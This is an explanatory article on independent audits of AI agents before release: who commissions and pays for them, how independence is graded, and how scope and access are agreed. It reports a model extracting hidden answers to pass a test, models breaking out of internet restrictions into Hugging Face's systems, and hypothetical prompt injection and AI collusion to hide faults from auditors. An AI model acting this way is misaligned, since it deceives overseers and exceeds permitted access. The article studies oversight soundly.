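# Independent audits of AI agents before release: who commissions them, what they certify, and how a score differs from a verdict

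## What an audit before release is

In an audit before release, an outside body examines an AI agent, or the developer's own tests of it, before the public can use it. In September 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. METR (2026) tried the model on five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic released the model on 22 September and published METR's summary that day in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and how it tested it.

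METR took no payment for testing Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR did not set out to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess its alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend). People therefore learn little from hearing only that METR tested the model.

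### What the auditor has in front of it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools and software that let it take many steps towards a goal. It might read files, run commands and search the web before returning a result. The software around the model is called the harness, or often the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its parts as a set of tools, a procedure for prompting the model, and error handling. The same model in two harnesses makes two agents, and there is no reason to expect them to perform equally well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it used its own harness, and OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's harness.

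Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an auditor's findings apply to the checkpoint the auditor tested. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version that, judging by its name, had fewer restrictions. If METR had received a checkpoint from a month earlier, its findings would apply to the released model only to the extent that later training had left the model unchanged.

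A run is one attempt by an agent at one test task, from first instruction to final result. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes how testers evaluate an agent. They put the model in a virtual environment, give it a task and some software tools, and prompt it step by step until it succeeds or reaches the maximum number of steps.

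Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to limit harmful use or behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity tasks to an older model and has added a classifier, an automatic filter, that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out. An auditor needs to know which safeguards were on during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. This is a sensible way to learn how the model behaves by itself, but the results apply to a system with fewer safeguards than the one customers receive.

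### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A tester can ask a chatbot a question and mark the answer, but an agent may work for hours on a single task. Help Net Security quotes Sean Heintz, a developer at the software company Clio, as saying that Opus 5.5 worked unattended for over 18 hours on an engineering task across six code repositories. A tester who looks only at the final output of such a run will miss most of what the agent did.

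Small failure rates also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it shows why a good record on short questions is weak evidence about long tasks.

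An audit that tests a model without tools can underestimate what the model could help someone do. The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about biological research, and in most instances the model scored well below human experts. The institute also piloted a method that let the model use bioinformatics software on research questions. With the software, the model performed better than it did alone and, according to NIST, sometimes exceeded the experts' baseline.

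The environment also often changes between runs. A website may load on one attempt and time out on the next, and a small difference at the fifth step can put the agent on a different path by the fiftieth. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that testers introduce many more sources of variance as they move from a model to a system to several agents together. "It's a mess," she said. Unlike a chatbot that can only reply, an agent can also act on the environment in ways that spoil the test. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

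Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, and users change their habits. A new harness can make a conclusion misleading even if the model stays the same.

### Developer, customer and third party

Opus 5.5 is a convenient example because all three kinds of tester worked on it before its release. Its developer, Anthropic, tested most widely, with evaluations ranging from biology to prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent). In one evaluation, the model tried to get round the limits set for it about 85% less often than two of Anthropic's earlier models did. No outsider can easily match a developer's access to its own model, but the developer also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues point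 to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that close-knit teams can also talk themselves out of their doubts.

Customers test whether the agent does their work. At Deloitte Consulting, Opus 5.5 on its lowest effort setting caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews, compared with 56% for its predecessor on a high setting. This result is useful to Deloitte and similar firms, but it doesn't show whether the same agent would help a stranger break into Deloitte's network, which Deloitte had no reason to test.

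Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two third-party evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. An independent third party is neither selling the agent nor planning to buy it, so its findings are more credible than the developer's. Its usual weakness is limited access, because much of the important information about a model is confidential. Brundage and colleagues centre their case on this trade-off between the company, which has the information but also a conflict of interest, and outsiders, who often have neither. Some evidence suggests that outside testing changes what reaches the public. The same paper credits British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

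### Evaluation, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any work that measures or describes an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used for training. An audit can include both. In an audit, a qualified party works systematically through the evidence to assure other people that a developer's statements are accurate, or that the developer meets the standards that apply to it. An evaluator can just report a score of 92 out of 100, but an auditor has to compare that score with a claim or a standard. A certifier also attests that a named system met a named standard on a given date. In *Early lessons*, the UK institute thought the science was too young for certification.

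Usage is looser than this. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested public comment on AI accountability, it treated audits, risk assessments and pre-release certifications all as types of evaluation. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) summarises the replies. Some respondents doubted that independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria for every aspect of a system, but NTIA's position was that auditors should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about performance, limitations and governance controls.

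That seems right as a minimum, because the claim itself serves as the criterion. If a developer states that its agent never sends an email without a person's approval, an auditor can look for emails it sent without approval. But the developer chooses the claims and may choose easy ones. Other respondents to NTIA feared a similar problem, which they called "audit-washing": using a weak audit to make a system look better than it is.

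Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which they define as both "rigorous third-party verification" of leading developers' claims about safety and security and an evaluation of those developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The definition covers how a company guards its models and makes safety decisions, as well as how a model performs, because, they argue, a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never sold.

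The paper is a proposal, and some of its 48 authors work for organisations that would do the auditing. Brundage and colleagues think even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are ordinary in older industries, and they propose assurance levels to show how far each audit can be relied on. METR's work on Opus 5.5 would count mainly as an evaluation, because it covered two claims about AI research and not the company's policies. Very few existing assessments would meet the paper's description of an audit, so it is more practical to use the word in a wider sense, for any outside examination of an agent or of its developer's tests.

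### From a score to a verdict

To audit a hypothetical agent that pays suppliers' invoices for small firms, an auditor gives it 100 test tasks, reads the runs and writes a report. The developer then decides what to do.

| Step | In the invented case | Who normally owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 92 of 100 tasks completed | Whoever ran the tests, auditor or developer |
| Judgement | "Adequate for supervised use" | The auditor |
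| Verdict | "Release to 500 customers" | The developer |

The auditor cannot calculate the judgement from the score. If the agent stopped and asked a person for help in all eight failed runs, the auditor might think "supervised use" a little strict. If it instead paid the wrong supplier and reported success in all eight, the score would still be 92, and the auditor could tell the two cases apart only by reading the runs. The auditor also has to consider how closely the test invoices resemble real ones, and whether the agent would have done better or worse in another harness.

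The verdict depends on further facts, some of which the auditor may never see. If each of the 500 customers gives the agent 20 invoices a day, it handles 10,000 a day and, at the failure rate in the test, gets about 800 of them wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong payment costs, how quickly the developer could withdraw the agent and, most of all, whether customers check the payments. The auditor made it a condition that the agent be "supervised", and the developer meets that condition only if those 500 firms have someone doing the checking.

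The developer gives the verdict on whether to release an agent because the product is its own. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that informs the developer's decision. A customer separately decides whether to buy, and may reasonably refuse an agent that the developer thought fit to sell.

For Opus 5.5, METR and Anthropic had fairly distinct roles. METR gathered evidence about AI research. Anthropic judged that the model was still far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the company's pace of development in any sustained way. Anthropic described the findings of external testing as consistent with this, but that did not amount to METR's approval, since METR had expressly not been checking Anthropic's thresholds.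 Anthropic then deployed the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for two earlier models. An auditor can also decide not to rely on its own score. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, called none of the resulting figures robust, and based its judgement on other evidence.

### The first outside tests, 2023 to 2024

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave the centre, and on 4 December that it had become METR, an independent nonprofit. METR counts 2023 as its first full year of operation. It still lacked basic materials, and on 16 December it offered a bounty for varied, hard tasks on which to measure autonomous agents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives two reasons why METR evaluates models in partnership with developers.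 METR wants to learn what the models can do and to try out working arrangements for third-party evaluators. The second reason helps explain why an unpaid test with a narrow remit could be worth METR's time.

Governments became involved at about the same point. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been building its testing team since November 2023. On 29 August 2024 its American counterpart announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The two institutes' first joint test covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published them on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint'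 test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing of a model before deployment. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges the American testers measured a success rate of 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model, and both teams could usually get round the safeguards they tested. They called the findings preliminary and cautioned that the safeguard results could not by themselves determine the model's risks. Their second joint test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covered OpenAI's o1 and was published on 18 December 2024, according to the AI Security Institute.

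## Who commissions the audit, who pays and who chooses the auditor

Developers, government institutes, legislatures, and buyers or insurers ask for audits of AI agents for different reasons. A developer wants to learn whether its agent is ready, and wants other people to believe the answer. A government institute looks for dangers to the public, while a legislature wants developers to follow its rules. A buyer or insurer mostly wants to avoid paying for the agent's mistakes.

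| Who asks | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who receives the report | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, or the auditor's donors | The developer | The developer, then often the public | The developer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, which does the testing itself | The developer, then often the public | The developer |
| Legislature (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | The developer, within legal limits | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The developer; the audit gives nobody a veto |
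| Buyer or insurer | Often the seller | Often the seller, subject to the buyer's approval | The buyer or insurer | The developer; a buyer can only refuse to buy, and an insurer to insure |

In every row of the table, the developer decides whether to release the agent. An audit can stop a release only by persuading the developer, or by making customers and insurers unwilling to deal with the developer.

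### Developers and the auditors they pick

Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. By mid-October Anthropic was also working with METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

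Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator needs expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. The evaluator should also hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

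OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls them good picks but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they may not coincide with a release. METR works for both companies, which suggests few organisations can yet do this work.

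An auditor can also evaluate a model without being commissioned. METR's *Featured Research* lists three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies had no involvement. Because the developers publish these models for anyone to download, METR did not need permission, but it could start only after the release.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both commission audits and carry them out. Governments pay their staff, so a developer cannot reward them with a fee or a second contract. They also work with private organizations. METR, for example, has a partnership with the UK institute and also gives technical help to the European AI Office.

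The institutes still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The American institute secured this through its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Public funding removes one conflict of interest but may leave another, because a government seeking investment from AI companies may not welcome a harsh report from its own institute.

### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act largely follows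 the California and New York laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

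The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also name the people involved, explain the method, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

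A developer can release a model without waiting for any of this, but the act requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or at deployment and to state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage, so an agent error such as paying the wrong supplier falls far below the threshold.

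The act also leaves each developer to set its own risk thresholds in a framework it writes itself, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a lax framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

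Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may do these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. OpenAI presented its four November agreements as keeping its commitments under the accord. Since those agreements start with training and internal use, a company can evidently claim to follow the accord without commissioning a test before each release.

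In the European Union, high-risk AI systems must go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, this may be the developer's own internal check or an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to do it. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

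A federal law could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit is due. Anthropic drafted one bill for Congress that leaked in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Illinois law lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's audit rule, as long as the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

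### Buyers and insurers

Buyers have narrower questions than governments. Desai thinks executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Large companies can put these questions into a purchasing contract, but small ones mostly have to accept whatever report the seller already has.

Accountants already offer the SOC 2 examination, in which an auditor checks a service company's controls over matters such as security. The company normally commissions and pays for the examination, then shows the report to many customers. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers SOC 2 together with a certificate for AI agents from AIUC, a company that links certification to insurance. The combined offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agent.

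Buyers could avoid the seller's influence by paying for an audit together. If an audit of the invoice-paying agent described earlier costs $50,000, hardly any of its 500 small customers would pay for it alone, but an equal split comes to $100 each. A firm that doesn't contribute can still read the result, though, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Someone also has to collect the money and appoint the auditor before the agent has any customers.

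### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Without lying, it can agree to a narrower scope, describe a serious fault in mild words, or accept the developer's explanation too readily. The Illinois act bars the most obvious conflict of interest, a fee that depends on the result. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year, and the act does not limit how many consecutive years the same auditor may serve.

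Other business between an auditor and a developer can matter more than the audit fee. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they assess, should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting Claude, and that interest would remain even if somebody else paid for the evaluation. The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such a partnership would disqualify an auditor there.

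*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. The company acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. This is a fair excuse for a first contract, but it will get weaker if Anthropic is still paying its evaluators directly in a few years.

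A developer has other ways to influence an auditor, even one it doesn't pay. Anthropic held a veto over a review that METR published in October 2026 but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In November, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for another assessment, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

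### METR's policy of taking no pay, and what audits cost

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for a model's use. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them run it. But METR says it also uses the access and tokens for research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them would make that work more expensive as well.

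Donors make the policy possible. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and research. Anthropic and Accenture's plans together come to at least $400 million a year, if they spread the money evenly over five years. The two sums are for different purposes, but they suggest how quickly commercial evaluators could outgrow the nonprofits.

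Labour is a large part of the cost of a deep audit. Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. Assuming each person costs $20,000 a month in pay and overheads, the staff cost $480,000. Computing is extra, and its cost grows with the number and length of the runs. METR's test of Opus 5.5 took ten business days. An audit of a small company's invoice agent might take less, but a price too low to cover time for reading the runs is suspect.

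Refusing payment doesn't satisfy every critic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

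Gyges is right that friendship can bias a judgement as easily as money can. His comparison with accountants is harder to apply, because there are many thousands of accountants and a client can easily find a stranger. People able to judge frontier models have often trained or worked alongside those who build them. For now, excluding everyone with such ties might leave only independent auditors who cannot do the job. His point about authority seems stronger to me, because even an auditor with generous access has only what Anthropic chooses to grant.

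### The case for paid professionals, and the replies

Donations cannot fund an audit of every agent, and METR's listed partners are among the largest developers. Most other companies will have to pay for their audits. Desai, chief executive of Schellman, argues that they should hire a professional auditor. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial interest in that argument.

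The argument rests on the rules that auditors already follow in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Under Desai's proposals, an assessor would disclose commercial relationships before starting, work to defined criteria, explain its methods and submit to independent quality review. Without such rules, two developers could both claim an independent assessment even if one assessment was far more rigorous than the other. An accredited firm that signs a careless report to please one developer also risks losing the accreditation that all its other work depends on.

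Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need claims they can check and settled methods for checking them, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. They do report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

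Audit firms also need to improve how they oversee their own use of AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council that found none of the six largest British audit firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

Which kind of auditor is suitable depends on what the audit covers. Checking whether a developer kept its logs, followed its release procedure and got the right signatures is ordinary audit work, and the Illinois audit consists largely of such questions. Whether an agent would try to evade its controls is a research question with no established method, and hiring an accredited firm doesn't change that. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack part of the necessary expertise. For the invoice agent, a professional firm with a competent tester on the team would probably do well.

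### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three axes. The first is control and payment. The second is the substrate, their word for the technical components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, guardrails and hosting. The third is evidence, which they grade by who could have altered it undetected.

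| Grade | Control and payment | Shared substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the developer pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs, with an outside witness to any change |
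| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to compromise only one axis. METR doesn't fit the first column neatly, because the developer doesn't pay it but can still withhold access. An Illinois auditor would get a 2, despite its legal right to see documents, because the developer hires and pays it.

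The second axis matters because auditors increasingly use AI models to read runs, and those models may miss the same faults as the agent. Suppose the agent and the reviewing model each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss a fault is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the 10% miss rate. At a correlation of 1, this is the full 10%, so the reviewing model catches none of the faults the agent missed.

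Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same problems. If the misses of every pair of reviewers have the same correlation ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not carry over to audits. Even so, nine AI approvals are much weaker evidence than nine independent approvals would be. People's errors overlap too, as in an older experiment they also cite, where 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

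Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when a reviewer is from the same model family as the agent, 90% of the reviewer's misses come from causes it shares with the agent. Of 100 faults that the agent missed, the first such reviewer would catch about 10. Adding a thousand more would leave the total at about 10, because they would all miss the other 90. This limit is a feature of their model and may be too pessimistic. They acknowledge that the data from the nine judges also fit a model without the limit, in which each extra reviewer finds a few more faults.

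### The grading applied to an invented audit

The developer of the invoice agent hires an outside firm and pays its fee, which earns a 2 for control. The firm uses an older version of the agent's model, connected through the same tools, to read the runs, which earns a 1. It relies on logs that the developer's cloud provider controls, which earns another 1. The overall grade is 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their scheme on four kinds of fault, all of which could happen here:

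- A supplier hides an instruction in a note on an invoice, and the agent obeys it and raises no alarm.
- The agent accepts a duplicate invoice on which someone has changed the payee.
- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
- The agent and the auditor's AI covertly cooperate to suppress a finding.

The hidden instruction may well deceive the older model too. A simple program that compares each invoice with its purchase order would catch the duplicate. Nobody can detect the rewritten log unless the record itself shows the change, and in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model the auditor also needs such a record to detect the covert cooperation. The developer can therefore improve the audit in several ways. The formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use gives the following chances that the auditor catches and reports a fault the agent missed.

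| Arrangement | Grades for control, substrate and evidence | Overall | Hidden instruction | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first arranged | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 26% | 0% |
| Another vendor's model and tools | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 46% | 0% |
| Tamper-evident logs instead | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| Both changes | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 46% | 46% |
| Both, and a regulator appoints and pays the firm | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 51% | 51% |

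Better logs are the first improvement to make, at least against someone who can choose how to cheat. Changing who pays adds only five points at the end, but this small gain depends on Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that a developer-paid firm reports 90% of the faults it catches, while a firm appointed and paid by a third party reports all of them. If the developer-paid firm reported only half, the 46% in the fourth row would fall to about 25%, and changing who pays would double it. Ghanem and Al-Bander present these reporting rates as assumptions, not measurements, and people who worry about conflicts of interest are in effect disputing the 90%.

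A small firm can make its checks more independent without special hardware or a second AI vendor. Under the scheme, a person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's components, so that check earns a 3 for substrate. A bookkeeper could go through all 100 test invoices in a few days, working from the suppliers' original documents instead of the agent's copies. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides "only well-attested irrelevance". A customer still couldn't learn from the grades whether those 100 invoices were the right ones to test.

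## Agreeing the scope, the access and the right to publish

Whether 100 test invoices are the right ones depends on the question the auditor has agreed to answer. The auditor and the developer agree on that question in a contract, which also sets out what the auditor may see and publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually write a separate contract for each engagement, and the public rarely sees the terms. Two audits described in the same words may therefore have been done under very different terms.

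### Choosing the task

An auditor can check the tests a developer has already run (confirmation), study the same question with its own methods (robustness), or supply expertise the developer lacks (supplementation). *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, names these as the three functions of outside assessment.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent reports a score of 92 out of 100 from its own tests and asks the auditor to confirm it. The auditor could rerun the tasks with the same prompts and scoring rules, and might find that the scoring program had counted half-finished payments as successes. It could check whether the test invoices resemble the ones customers receive. Or it could accept the score and assess whether 92 justifies calling the agent adequate for supervised use.

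Each of these checks has a limitation. To rerun a test properly, the auditor needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which the Forum admits is often hard to arrange. A review of a test's design won't catch bugs that appear only when somebody runs the test. A review of the developer's reasoning relies on documents that describe how the safeguards were meant to work, which may differ from how they perform under strain.

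Reviewers checking a developer's claim can still openly disagree with it. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, whose reviewers had also seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. That doesn't show the risk was high, because a review of someone else's argument can't establish much more than whether the argument is adequate.

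An auditor with its own methods can find risks that the developer never thought to test for. If the auditor and the developer reach the same answer by different methods, that answer is more credible. The Forum also counts adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, as robustness work. These testers need the safeguards switched on, whereas a team measuring what the model could do without safeguards needs a version with little safety training. A contract that promises "access to the model" without naming the version could rule out one of these tests.

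Supplementation is the least like an audit. A biosecurity specialist might design tests for a developer whose staff know little biology, which may make the tests much better. But the specialist has then helped build the developer's evidence, so somebody else should check it.

The Forum suggests that checking selected tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that a model near or past one may also need independent methods. The developer normally learns how close the model is to a threshold from its own tests, so an error in those tests could lead it to order too shallow an audit.

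### One release, or the company over time

An audit of a single release has a clear subject and an end date. In January 2025 METR argued that such audits were not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. Employees may use a new model for months before its release, often with permissions that no customer would have. An auditor who starts two weeks before the launch is too late to prevent harm from that use.

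*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) develops this case. Developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of their own AI research. But most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface and haven't seen the systems in which the company uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weakness was in OpenAI's internal controls, which an ordinary pre-release test of a model would not have examined.

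Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a sound examination of one part. Suppose an audit accurately reports that the invoice agent performs well, but the developer's accounts department uses an experimental version that the audit did not examine and that can also change suppliers' bank details.

Two further errors in setting the scope come from overlooking how the parts of a system fit together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out in a harness that splits the request into many innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but fail to secure its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

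METR's first Frontier Risk Report is an example of an assessment not tied to a launch date. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence about the risk that agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. Such an assessment can also make a later release test quicker. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the questionnaire from the pilot.

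Charnock and colleagues would go further and have evaluators work inside the company continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They accept periodic reviews only as an interim step. In the first such pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

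The Hugging Face investigation shows that on-site access isn't enough. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

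A customer may learn from audits of a company over time that the company is well run, but learn nothing about the version on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the frequency of each check by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance at intervals, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the live service's behaviour automatically. The invoice developer could do a modest version of this with a yearly review of its procedures and a short retest whenever it changes the model, the tools or the filters.

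### What the auditor can see

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose describing access by how evaluators can use the model, what they learn about it, and how much time they have. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An auditor with full training records but only four days to read them will probably end up relying on the developer's summary.

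| Access | What it lets the auditor do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Give the agent tasks and read its outputs | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Safeguards removed | Measure what the model can do if refusals and filters fail | How well the safeguards work |
| Raw reasoning | Read what the model wrote while working out its answer | Causes of behaviour that the model didn't write down |
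| Several checkpoints | See when in training a behaviour appeared | What in the training produced it |
| Training records | Look for rewards that encouraged bad behaviour | Runs or data missing from the records |
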